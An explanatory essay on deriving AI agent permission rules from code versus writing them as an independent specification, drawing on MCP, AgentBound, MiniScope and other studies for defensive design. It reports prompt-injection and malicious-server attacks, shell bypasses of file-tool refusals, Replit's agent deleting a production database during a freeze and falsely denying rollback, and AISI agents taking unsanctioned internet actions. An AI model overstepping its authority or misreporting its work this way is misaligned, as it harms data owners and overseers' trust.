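# Should AI agent permission rules be derived from the code or written separately as an independent specification?

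## What is an agent's permission envelope, and where can its rules come from?

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it take actions such as reading a file, changing a database or sending an email. Its permission envelope is the set of actions that the enforced permission rules allow. Engineers can generate these rules from the system itself, with a program that reads the agent's source code, tool descriptions or activity logs. Alternatively, the agent's owner can write them separately, based on the agent's purpose and the harm it could do, and then check the agent against them. The two methods can produce rule files that look identical, but only the separately written file contains information that was not already in the system.

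### How an agent acts

A hypothetical company has an invoice agent that answers customers who write in about their bills. The agent looks up the invoice and the customer's record, then emails a reply. Its first release has one tool for each of these three tasks, and the email tool sends only to addresses in the company's customer records.

The language model can do none of this alone, because it only produces text. A surrounding program carries out the actions in a loop, which *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes. The program collects a list of available tools and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's context and sends everything back. This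 repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops the loop, for example after a timeout.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client, running inside the agent's host application, connects to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a "tools/list" request and receives each tool's name, description and expected arguments. To run a tool, it sends "tools/call" with the tool's name and arguments. The list may change over time. A server can also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server.

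The MCP standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it supplies no mechanism for refusing. Bühler and colleagues point out that MCP defines messages and roles and leaves enforcement to the host application. Many servers run as sub-processes of the agent on the user's own machine, where they inherit the agent's operating-system privileges. An agent can therefore do more than its advertised tool list shows. In their paper, a malicious "Google Maps" server builds a different network address from character codes and sends a place lookup to an attacker's machine, which the tool's description does not mention.

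Tools also need credentials, such as a password, an access token or the logged-in user's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may do what they are requesting. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a given request. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) examines a database loss in which the identity boundary failed because one login could reach both the data and the backups, and the authorisation system had no basis for treating the two differently.

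The enforcement point is the component outside the model that intercepts a proposed call and applies the rules to it. It can allow the call, block it or ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a rule type for each outcome (allow, deny and ask). According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A deny rule covering every Amazon Web Services command therefore blocks even the harmless listing command, including when a narrower allow rule names it. The outcome for calls that match no rule depends on the mode the user has chosen. In one mode, a second model judges whether each action is acceptable, instead of a person.

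Rules of this kind check the agent's request, but they have much less control over what a program does once it is running. Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning "git push" misses the same push written as "git -C . push", and that a rule against reading a file does not stop a Python script that opens the file itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code and two other command-line agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a file write refused by the file tool succeeded through the shell.

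A sandbox closes much of that gap. The operating system confines a process, and everything the process starts, to certain files and network addresses, regardless of the command's text. UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* reduce the arrangement to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. OpenAI's Codex has a separate setting for each. In Claude Code the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, so on a fresh installation the permission rules are the only layer. Where there are several layers, the envelope is the set of actions that all of them allow.

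### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a rule

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live company database even though he had declared a code freeze. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that no rollback was possible, and he recovered the data himself. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's side, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development.

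The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Development and production shared one database, the agent had direct access to it, and SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze was impossible within Replit's architecture. Deleting the records was therefore always within the agent's permission envelope, even though Lemkin repeatedly typed that it was forbidden. Replit has since changed the agent's access. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent now works on a separate development database, reads production data through a read-only copy, and cannot change the production database.

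Li and colleagues explain the weakness of prompt rules using Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, a classic test from operating-system security. A reference monitor must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and it must be possible to verify that it is correct. They find that prompt rules meet none of these three criteria. The system prompt, the user's request and the contents of any file the agent reads all go to the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart.

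*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested both kinds of control. Dhuri gave coding agents a one-page rules file, switched off their vendors' permission prompts, and placed a gate with no model in it in front of a mock service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 gated steps, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. In runs with no gate and a neutral file, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 cases. The study does show an agent attempting forbidden requests despite having the rules file, and the gate blocking them. It cannot show whether the file makes attempts rarer, because there were too few attempts and a script error kept the gate in place at three of the four boundaries in every run with the rules file and every run with no file.

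Instructions are still useful, even though they don't change the envelope. They influence which calls the model proposes, and an agent that proposes fewer forbidden calls wastes less time on refusals.

### Four sets of actions

An action here means a tool call together with its arguments and target, such as "send this text to this address"; "send email" alone is too coarse. Four sets of actions are enough to describe what can go wrong with a rule file.

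| Set | What it contains | Invoice agent, release 1 |
|---|---|---|
| R, the capabilities | Everything the code, tools and credentials make possible | Read any invoice or customer record; email any customer |
| A, the authorised actions | Everything the owner of the agent and its data means to allow | Read the records of a customer who has asked about a bill; email that customer |
| N, the needed actions | What the task in hand requires | Read one invoice and one customer record; send one reply |
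| P, the permission envelope | What the enforced rules let through | Depends on where the rules come from |

The agent can take only the actions in R ∩ P, those that are both possible and permitted. Over-permission is P minus A, the actions the rules allow but the owner never meant to allow. Under-permission is N minus P, the actions the task needs but the rules block. A rule file avoids both errors exactly when N ⊆ P ⊆ A. If a task needs an action the owner has not authorised, no P satisfies both conditions, and someone must either authorise the action or give up the task.

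Some over-permission is dormant. A rule that permits refunds does no harm while the agent has no refund tool, because the refund lies outside R. When a developer adds that tool, the rule takes effect without anyone editing it. Under-permission tends to show up sooner, since work stops or goes wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes one organisation's year of internal deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from partial information and broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. This single self-report shows that both failures happen, but not how often.

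The principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is a stricter ideal than P ⊆ A. Under this principle, a program should run with only the privileges its job requires, which would shrink P to N. *SkillScope* (2026) applies the principle to agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code. It counts an action as over-privileged if the user's prompt does not authorize it or the task does not need it. The same action can therefore be over-privileged in one task but not in another.

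N is hard to define. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that there may not be a single smallest sufficient set of permissions. If a customer's balance appears both on the invoice and in the customer record, permission to read either is enough, and neither permission includes the other. Choosing between them is a security decision, and there is no standard rule for making it. In practice, grants far exceed any version of N. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 language-model agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary more than 30% of the time.

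A is the hardest set to establish because it may exist only in the owner's head. Engineers can investigate R by examining the system, and they can read P from the rules. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded what three coding agents proposed during ordinary operations work and what their model-based permission checkers decided. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke restrictions that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved this. The percentages depend on what the benchmark's designers chose to count as authorised, but a checker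 cannot apply a restriction it has not been given.

### Two sources for the rules

With derived rules, P = f(R), where f is a procedure that computes permissions from the system. It may analyse source code or read tool descriptions. AgentBound, for example, generates a manifest from a tool server's source code, declaring which capabilities the server may use. A separate engine then enforces the manifest. Developers who reviewed such manifests judged 80.9% of them correct without changes. A variant computes P from observed use, permitting only what the agent has done so far, according to its log.

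A does not appear in f(R). The procedure can broaden capabilities, for instance from one network address to the whole network, or leave some out. But leaving one out because it is dangerous requires a judgement about what ought to happen, which has to come from outside R.

Someone writing an independent specification bases P on A, not on the implementation, and then compares P with R. R minus P contains capabilities that the rules block, and for each one someone must decide whether to remove the capability or correct the specification. P minus R contains permissions that no code can use, which are candidates for deletion. P can only approximate A, because an owner can forget a case or describe it badly.

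A rule file's format doesn't show how its rules originated. When a Claude Code user answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves an allow rule to a settings file. The user approved that rule, but its content came from an action the agent had just proposed. After a few months, a file of such rules may look like a policy that someone wrote deliberately.

Software can also infer rules from a user's request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that computes a permission set when someone assigns a task, using the task's text, the agent's role and existing policy. The system withholds every credential outside that set. Rules inferred this way draw on the user's stated intent, which the code does not contain. But they are still a program's estimate of N or A, and Yang and colleagues'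 results suggest that the request often omits the limits that matter.

The invoice agent's next two releases show how the approaches differ. Release 2 adds a refund tool, which the owner has not authorised. If the company regenerates its rules from the code, R now includes refunds, and so does P unless the procedure excludes them. If the company uses a specification written for release 1, P doesn't change, so the enforcement point blocks refunds and the comparison lists them as a capability without permission. Release 3 changes the existing email tool so that it can write to any address. A rule that allows the email tool without limiting recipients permits this, whether the rule was written separately or generated from the code. The specification blocks it only if its author restricted the recipients at release 1.

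## How are permission rules generated from code, tools and requests?

The main argument for generating rules is that it saves work. An engineer could write rules for the invoice agent's three tools in an afternoon, but many agents connect to much larger services. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, counted 247 methods in Slack's programming interface and 184 in Zoom's. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 on model fees to generate two manifests for each of 296 popular MCP servers, or about 17 cents per manifest. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took about 20 minutes per server. That time adds up across thousands of servers, and someone has to recheck each manifest whenever the code changes, while a generator can run automatically at every release.

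How good the rules are depends largely on what the generator reads. It may read source code, watch the program run, look up a provider's published permission tables or interpret the user's request. (Cloud platforms also generate rules from activity logs.)

### Reading the source code

AgentBound's generator is an agent that reads a server's code and documentation, then picks capabilities from a fixed vocabulary with entries such as "read files", "execute operating-system commands" and "general outgoing network access". Bühler and colleagues built this vocabulary by matching 16 uses of agents in the research literature to Android's permissions. They dropped the entries specific to phones and added some for desktop computers, such as access to environment variables, the settings through which programs often receive secret keys.

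Generation has two stages. In the first, a small model, GPT-5 mini, explores the server's repository one directory level at a time, skipping dependency files to keep the text within the model's limits. It drafts a manifest that briefly describes the server and lists the capabilities the server appears to need, with a reason for each. A validator rejects any draft that leaves out a reason or uses a term outside the vocabulary. Because the model's output varies between runs, the program collects five drafts. In the second stage, a larger model, GPT-5, receives the five drafts and the code and produces one manifest. Merging mostly removes capabilities. Among the manifests that maintainers later accepted, the drafts typically had at least as many capabilities as the final version, with extras such as screen capture.

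The manifest generated from the code specifies the kinds of access a server gets, but not always the targets. For example, it may grant outgoing network access without naming a host. The user then has to supply the exact web address or directory when the agent starts the server, unless the server's developer has already put fixed ones in the manifest.

The choice of permission vocabulary matters too. When Bühler and colleagues gave the generator Android's full permission list instead, it assigned text-message and camera permissions to some servers that have no such hardware. Those servers control a phone attached to the computer, and to do that they need permission to run shell commands.

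The researchers posted 96 of the manifests to the servers' public repositories and asked the maintainers to check whether they were right. About 74% never answered. The published percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, 4 rejections and 4 discussions still open, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% appears to be 17 out of 21 settled replies. If two of those replies had gone the other way, the figure would have changed by nearly ten points, and maintainers who reply to such a request may not be typical. One maintainer objected that the server only called web services and had no need to read files. Another wanted access to environment variables limited to the ones the server used.

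No maintainer reported a missing capability, but the comparison with hand-written manifests suggests that some were missing. It covered 48 servers and 17 capabilities, or 816 yes-or-no entries. The generated and hand-written versions agreed on 787 entries (96.4%) and were identical for 28 servers. But 23 of the 29 mismatches were capabilities that the human had listed and the generator had left out, including four for one server, Clerk. Maintainers may find it easier to judge listed capabilities than to notice missing ones. The 96.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because a typical server uses only about three of the 17 capabilities, so even an empty manifest would have agreed with the human one on roughly four entries in five.

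Both checks measured how well a manifest describes R, the capabilities. A maintainer could therefore truthfully answer that a manifest is accurate even if the server does far more than its users would want.

### Scanning the code and running it

Cheaper methods work without a language model. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a toolkit that detects capabilities through static and dynamic analysis. The static analysis searches the code, without running it, for patterns that indicate a capability. For instance, it counts a call to Python's "subprocess.run" as command execution. The dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container and sends hostile inputs to its tools, while a monitor in the operating system's kernel records the resulting commands, file activity and network connections.

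Huang and colleagues tried both static analysis and running the servers on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which the analyser does not support. Running the servers exposed all nine. The analyser still gave the seven JavaScript servers a risk score of 0.0, which a team generating rules from the scan alone could easily have read as "needs no permissions". JavaScript is a common language for MCP servers, and Bühler and colleagues cite a finding that 93.3% of them use either JavaScript or Python.

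The dynamic result also needs caution, because five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to hidden prompts. The monitor probably detected behaviour the servers shared rather than their individual flaws. The test included no harmless servers, so the monitor's false alarm rate is unknown. Dynamic analysis also covers only the code that its inputs trigger. If the invoice agent's refund function ran only for disputed invoices, the analysis would miss it unless a test included a disputed invoice.

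The toolkit can also scan tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues ran it on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide malicious instructions in a tool's description, and it flagged 367 of them. The other 124 did not explicitly indicate a capability, so a keyword search had nothing to match.

*SkillScope* reads and runs code to answer the narrower question of whether a task needs a given action. One real skill in the study, "deep-work", is described as tracking work sessions locally and drawing a heatmap of them. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. An inventory of the skill's capabilities would list all of these actions without showing which ones the task needs.

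SkillScope first builds a graph of a skill's actions from its written instructions and scripts, with links showing the order of steps and the flow of data. A language model compares each action with the skill's declared purpose and flags those that do not clearly fit. For each flagged action, SkillScope traces the paths that lead to it and has a model write user requests that would trigger those paths, along with any sample files the requests need. It then runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the flagged action removed. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task still succeeded without it. Finally, SkillScope rewrites the skill so that any action it found over-privileged runs only when a request calls for it.

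On 200 hand-labelled skills, the system's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 94.53%. Among 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, the first screening flagged 8,328 and the paired runs confirmed 6,590, just under one in ten of all the skills. In a separate test, the rewriting cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still finished.

Removing an action and checking whether the task still succeeds gives evidence about N, the needed actions, that reading code alone rarely provides. The judgement about authorisation is weaker because it depends on how a model interprets requests that another model wrote from the skill's structure and declared purpose. If the publisher of "deep-work" had described it as a tool that tracks sessions and shares reports, more of the generated requests might have asked for sharing, and sending the report would then have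 looked legitimate.

### Looking up the provider's permission tables

For online services, much of the inventory already exists. Many of them use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on a user's account without learning the password. The application receives a token with one or more scopes, and the provider publishes which methods each scope lets it call. For example, a scope might allow reading calendar events or managing a whole calendar.

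MiniScope turns these tables into rules. It compares the methods that each scope unlocks, and if one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first below the second in a hierarchy. When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables can take only whole-number values:

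minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), where x(s) = 1 if the set includes scope s and 0 if it does not,

subject to the condition that, for every call in the plan, the set includes at least one scope that unlocks it.

The program weights each scope by the number of methods it unlocks and searches for the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not find this set, because the scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised in more than one way. If the user has already granted some scopes, the program keeps them and searches for the addition with the lowest weight.

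The user sees any new scopes and can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials away from the agent and attaches them to a call only after checking the call against the granted scopes. In tests on synthetic requests to ten real applications, this added 1–6% to running time. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes directly, proprietary models found the optimal set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. The solver also identified six existing connectors, the ready-made links between AI assistants and services, that held more permissions than they needed.

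The solver's guarantee applies only to the plan it is given, and that plan comes from an agent that MiniScope treats as untrusted. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a reply to an email about a film night. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope correctly determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail and asks the user for it. The defence works if the user notices that answering an invitation should not require permission to delete mail. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the system asked for confirmation on between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user, so users would often have to make this kind of check.

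The number of methods a scope unlocks is also a rough guide to harm. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events unlocks more methods than the general scope for reading events. MiniScope therefore ranks the public-events scope as more sensitive, even though it covers only events that are already public.

A deeper problem is that a scope specifies a type of operation but not its target. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that a scope can permit sending email but cannot express "send this reply to this customer", and that dividing scopes more finely would not change this. It instead proposes authorising the specific operations that a task implies. A scope for sending email would have let the invoice agent email any address from the first release.

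### When there is no smallest set

Suppose an agent has to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. According to Google's tables, either of two scopes is enough. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* compares what else they allow:

| Scope | Methods unlocked | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
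| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Call the two sets of unlocked methods B and C. Both contain the one method the task needs. B also contains methods for changing BigQuery data that C lacks, and C contains methods for reading other services that B lacks. So B ⊄ C and C ⊄ B, and no other sufficient scope lies strictly inside either one. Both sets are minimal, and neither is the minimum. A solver that counts methods, as MiniScope's does, would choose "bigquery" because 286 is less than 565, and the agent would receive more than twice as many ways to change things. A solver that counted state-changing methods would choose the other scope and let the agent read from 27 services. (The paper infers state changes mainly from each method's request type, which may explain why a read-only scope has any.)

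To see how common this is, the study generated tasks from the tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found that 3.2% of Google tasks had no unique smallest set, compared with 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365. The Microsoft range covers three modes of authorisation, and its upper end comes from only 24 tasks. Google's finer scopes probably account for much of the gap. The tasks follow the tables' groupings of methods, so the rates describe the permission systems and do not show how often a working agent would run into the problem.

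Microsoft publishes a privilege level from 1 to 4 for almost every permission, but these levels are seldom enough to choose between competing permissions. In the two modes with enough data, 67.4% and 74.4% of competing pairs have the same level. In one such pair, both permissions are level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11.

Language models do no better at this part of the problem. When six frontier models chose from lists of minimal and larger permission sets, they picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Yet in 22.1% of decisions, another listed option was at least as good as the model's choice on all four of the study's risk measures and better on at least one. A benchmark that tested only for minimality would give these models a nearly perfect score.

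A provider could remove many of these ties by adding an intermediate permission. Until it does, someone has to choose between broad read access and narrow write access. *Incomparable Minima* recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. This would be a small change to MiniScope, which already prompts the user, but the prompt would have to explain a trade-off that few users have thought about.

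### Inferring permissions from the request

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can turn a user's request into permission rules. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Given the instruction and the environment, the model must write a policy specifying which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and automated checks determine whether the task succeeds under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

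Frontier models often both left out permissions that the task required and granted access that was unused or sensitive. Making a model more cautious might remove some of the excess access, but it would also remove more of the permissions the task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) takes the presence of both errors as evidence that authority is not a single quantity that can be raised or lowered.

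More reasoning time did not help either. Each model became more consistent in its own type of mistake, granting either too much access or too little. Yan and colleagues suspect that one pass is not enough to find all the necessary access and reject the rest, so they split the job in two. The model first simulates the task and lists all the access it might require, then checks each entry for relevance and sensitivity. This method raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested.

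Scoring a generated policy requires a correct answer to compare it with, and in AuthBench people provide that answer. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, likewise gave each of 2,000 synthetic tasks a reviewed limit on the authority it needed. They used these limits to train a small model to attempt less, and the share of test runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Limits can be reviewed in advance for a fixed set of tasks, but an agent in daily use receives requests that nobody has labelled. Tu and Tu present their training as an addition to permission gates and sandboxes.

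*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* measures both kinds of error in a design that Noyan proposed earlier in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. An agent receives a permission only if three sources all allow it: a fixed limit for the department, a classifier that reads the task description, and a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and emailing outsiders. The data are 600 task descriptions for a fictional company with six departments. Each description is labelled with the permissions the task needs, out of a possible 15.

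The evaluation compared two main classifiers on 100 held-out tasks. RoBERTa-large, a fairly small text model, was trained on the other 500 descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, received six examples in its instructions.

| Share of tasks with | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one permission too many | 23% | 42% |
| at least one needed permission missing | 21% | 11% |

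The study's standard for deployment, set before the experiments, required that fewer than 10% of tasks have a missing permission and that average precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct) be at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. Raising RoBERTa's confidence threshold brought precision to 0.941, but 27% of tasks were then missing a permission. At Haiku's most permissive setting, 10% of tasks were still missing a permission, and precision fell to 0.697.

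Some of the errors came from the list of permissions rather than the classifier. At the recommended setting, the permission for reading databases accounted for a quarter of RoBERTa's excess grants. It covers both harmless and confidential records, so no classifier could grant access to the harmless ones without the confidential ones. The biggest all-round improvement came in a hypothetical variant where a fixed list of approved cases, instead of the model, governed external email. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks with a missing permission fell from 21% to 18%.

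Compared with giving every task all 15 permissions, the department ceilings alone reduced risk-weighted exposure by 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because it counts wrongly withheld permissions as removed exposure. The improvement from the classifier is still large, and it comes from information in the task description that a department's role does not contain.

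This dependence on the description is also a weakness, because anyone who can alter the text, for instance by planting instructions in a document that feeds into it, can make the classifier grant more permissions. The study therefore also tested what remains if an attacker gets past the classifier. The combination rules, which the author wrote by hand from the company's policy document, reduced the risk-weighted ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6%. They also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the department's ceiling included both, and the rules removed the one the task needed before it began.

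## What can rules generated from the system catch?

If a team generates permission rules from an agent, confirming that the agent can do only what the rules allow shows very little. The rules become more useful if the team keeps them fixed and checks later versions of the agent against them.

### The circularity argument

The argument applies to a generator that finds every capability and permits all of them. It has four steps:

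1. The generator computes P, the permission envelope, from R, the capabilities. It permits whatever it finds, so R ⊆ P.
2. The check tests whether R ⊆ P. It therefore passes for every agent, whatever the agent can do.
3. A, the set of authorised actions, is not an input to the generator or to the check. Two owners who run the same code but want different things from it get the same rules and the same pass.
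4. A result that comes out the same whether or not R ⊆ A is no evidence that R ⊆ A.

The check always passes, whether or not the agent's capabilities are all authorised (Pr(pass | R ⊆ A) = Pr(pass | R ⊄ A) = 1), so a pass should not change anyone's confidence that they are all authorised.

Suppose two companies run release 2 of the invoice agent, which adds the refund tool. One wants its agent to pay refunds and the other has forbidden it. Both run the generator and get a file that permits refunds. The check then reports no violations for either company, even though the second company's agent can now pay refunds against its wishes.

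Real generators miss things, and the check has a limited use in catching these mistakes. If a manifest leaves out a capability that the running server has, the check fails. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) studied a similar question for ordinary programs. They generated specifications from test runs, then measured how much the specifications had to change before an automatic checker could prove that the program always satisfied them. Small sets of tests captured nearly all the behaviour that the checker required.

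The proof also ruled out runtime exceptions, the errors that interrupt a running program. Almost no one wants these errors, so a checker can look for them without asking the program's owner. Refunds have no comparable default, so a checker needs the owner to specify which ones are allowed.

### Frozen and regenerated rules

The reply to the circularity argument is that rules generated from one release can be used to test a later one. The test checks whether the rules cover everything the agent can do. If a team regenerates the rules for release 2, that release passes automatically. If the team keeps the rules from release 1, release 2 fails when it can do something those rules don't cover.

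| Situation | Rules regenerated at every release | Rules frozen at release 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A new refund tool that the owner has not authorised | Allowed | Blocked |
| A new refund tool that the owner wants | Allowed | Blocked until someone updates the rules |
| The email tool can now write to any address, and the frozen rule names only the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| The email tool can now write to any address, and the frozen rule limits recipients to customers | Allowed | Blocked |
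| The owner withdraws an authorisation, and the code stays the same | Allowed | Allowed |

Frozen rules therefore detect some changes, but they don't show whether the owner wanted them. They also preserve any errors present when they were generated. Rules generated from release 1 of the invoice agent would have let it read every customer's records, which is more than the owner meant to allow, and no later comparison with P₁ would reveal the problem.

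Before the team freezes the file, a reviewer who knows what the agent is for can correct this by reading the generated rules, deleting or narrowing the ones the owner doesn't want, and approving the rest. The approved file then contains information about A, which came from the reviewer.

The team can still run the generator at every release, as long as it only reports differences from the approved file and a person decides on each one before the enforced rules change. Whether the generator's output needs approval to take effect matters more than how often it runs.

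A baseline can also come from the agent's recorded behaviour. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's runs and builds a graph of its tools, linking one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first in at least one benign run. The system also restricts the inputs each tool may receive. For the invoice agent, such a graph would block a refund straight after an invoice lookup if no benign run had contained that sequence. But someone has to decide which runs are benign. If the training data included a run in which the agent wrongly paid a refund straight after looking up an invoice, the graph would permit that sequence.

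### Testing old manifests on malicious servers

Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound with frozen rules on four MCP servers with known malicious behaviour, taken from a public dataset. For each server, they used a manifest that AgentBound had generated from the benign original, and they checked it by hand. A tester approved the specific permissions when each server started.

| Server | Attack | Result |
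|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | The server contacted a different network host | Blocked |
| Weather | The server contacted a different network host | Blocked |
| Time | The tool's description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through another server | Not blocked |
| WeChat | A flaw let an attacker alter the server's database queries | Not blocked |

AgentBound runs each server in an isolated container. At startup it looks up the network addresses of the permitted hosts, and its firewall blocks outgoing traffic to any other address. The map server could therefore reach Google's map service but not the attacker's machine. The attack through the time server changed only the details of a transfer, which still went to a permitted destination. The WeChat server needs its database to work, so the altered queries travelled over a connection that the manifest allowed.

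Four tests are too few to estimate a success rate, but the pattern makes sense. The frozen rules stopped the two attacks that needed new access and missed the two that misused existing access. Bühler and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach.

The two successful blocks also depended on how specific the rules were. The original map server and the malicious one both need outgoing network access, so a manifest that granted it without naming a host would have allowed both. The blocks worked because the manifest named the host, so a user who carelessly approved another host at startup could have removed the protection.

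The researchers did not regenerate any manifest from the malicious code, so the outcome can only be inferred. A generator reading the altered map server would again have found that it needs outgoing network access, and the list of capabilities would have stayed the same. If the generator had also worked out the disguised new address and recorded it as a fixed host, the firewall would have let the traffic through. If it had missed the address, the firewall would still have blocked the traffic, but only by luck. A language model might have detected the disguise and flagged it, but a manifest has no field for warnings, so the warning would have had to reach a person some other way.

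The researchers wrote the manifests for the study's remaining tests by hand, so those tests are evidence about AgentBound's enforcement, not about derived rules. In one test, a weather tool behaved normally for three calls, then changed its description to make the agent look for secret keys. AgentBound stopped the attack. The change happened while the server was running, so even a team that regenerates its rules at every release would still have had the older rules in force.

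### An incident inside the sandbox

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents can misuse permitted access without any attacker. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

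No agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to limit how they used the internet. AISI writes that it was not clear earlier that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

R and P thus both included open internet access, while A covered only what the task required. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure and distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

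A rule generator reading AISI's configuration would have found open internet access and permitted it. The check that R ⊆ P would then have passed for all 122 runs, including the ten with unsanctioned actions. Rules learned from ordinary runs might have done better if those runs had contacted only a few download sites. But some of the unsanctioned actions took place on GitHub, where an agent could well go for tools, so a list of permitted hosts might have allowed them. A rule that distinguished downloading from posting would have been more useful, but its author would have needed to know that AISI wanted only the downloads.

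The incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the task, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the intended scope, but similar behaviour occurred in runs with correct instructions. When it published the report, AISI could not say to what extent the agent believed the whole situation was fictional.

AISI also writes that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and finer network controls for these tests.

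### Learning rules from working programs

Software engineers had the same problem long before AI agents existed. Tools that check programs for errors need specifications, and programmers have been reluctant to write them. *Mining Specifications* (2002), by Ammons, Bodík and Larus, proposed learning the specifications from running programs instead. Their tool records a program's calls to a software library and summarises the frequent patterns, but not the rare ones, as a state machine that defines which calls may follow one another. The method assumes that a working program mostly uses the library correctly. *Specification Mining*, a University of Washington project page, states the assumption as "Common behavior is correct behavior."

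If rare patterns are discarded, P no longer contains all of R, so a program can fail a check against its own mined rules. In the paper's example, a server program normally closes its network socket when it finishes, but a seldom-used branch exits without closing it. Rules mined from ordinary runs would require the program to close the socket, so a checker that examined every branch could find the fault.

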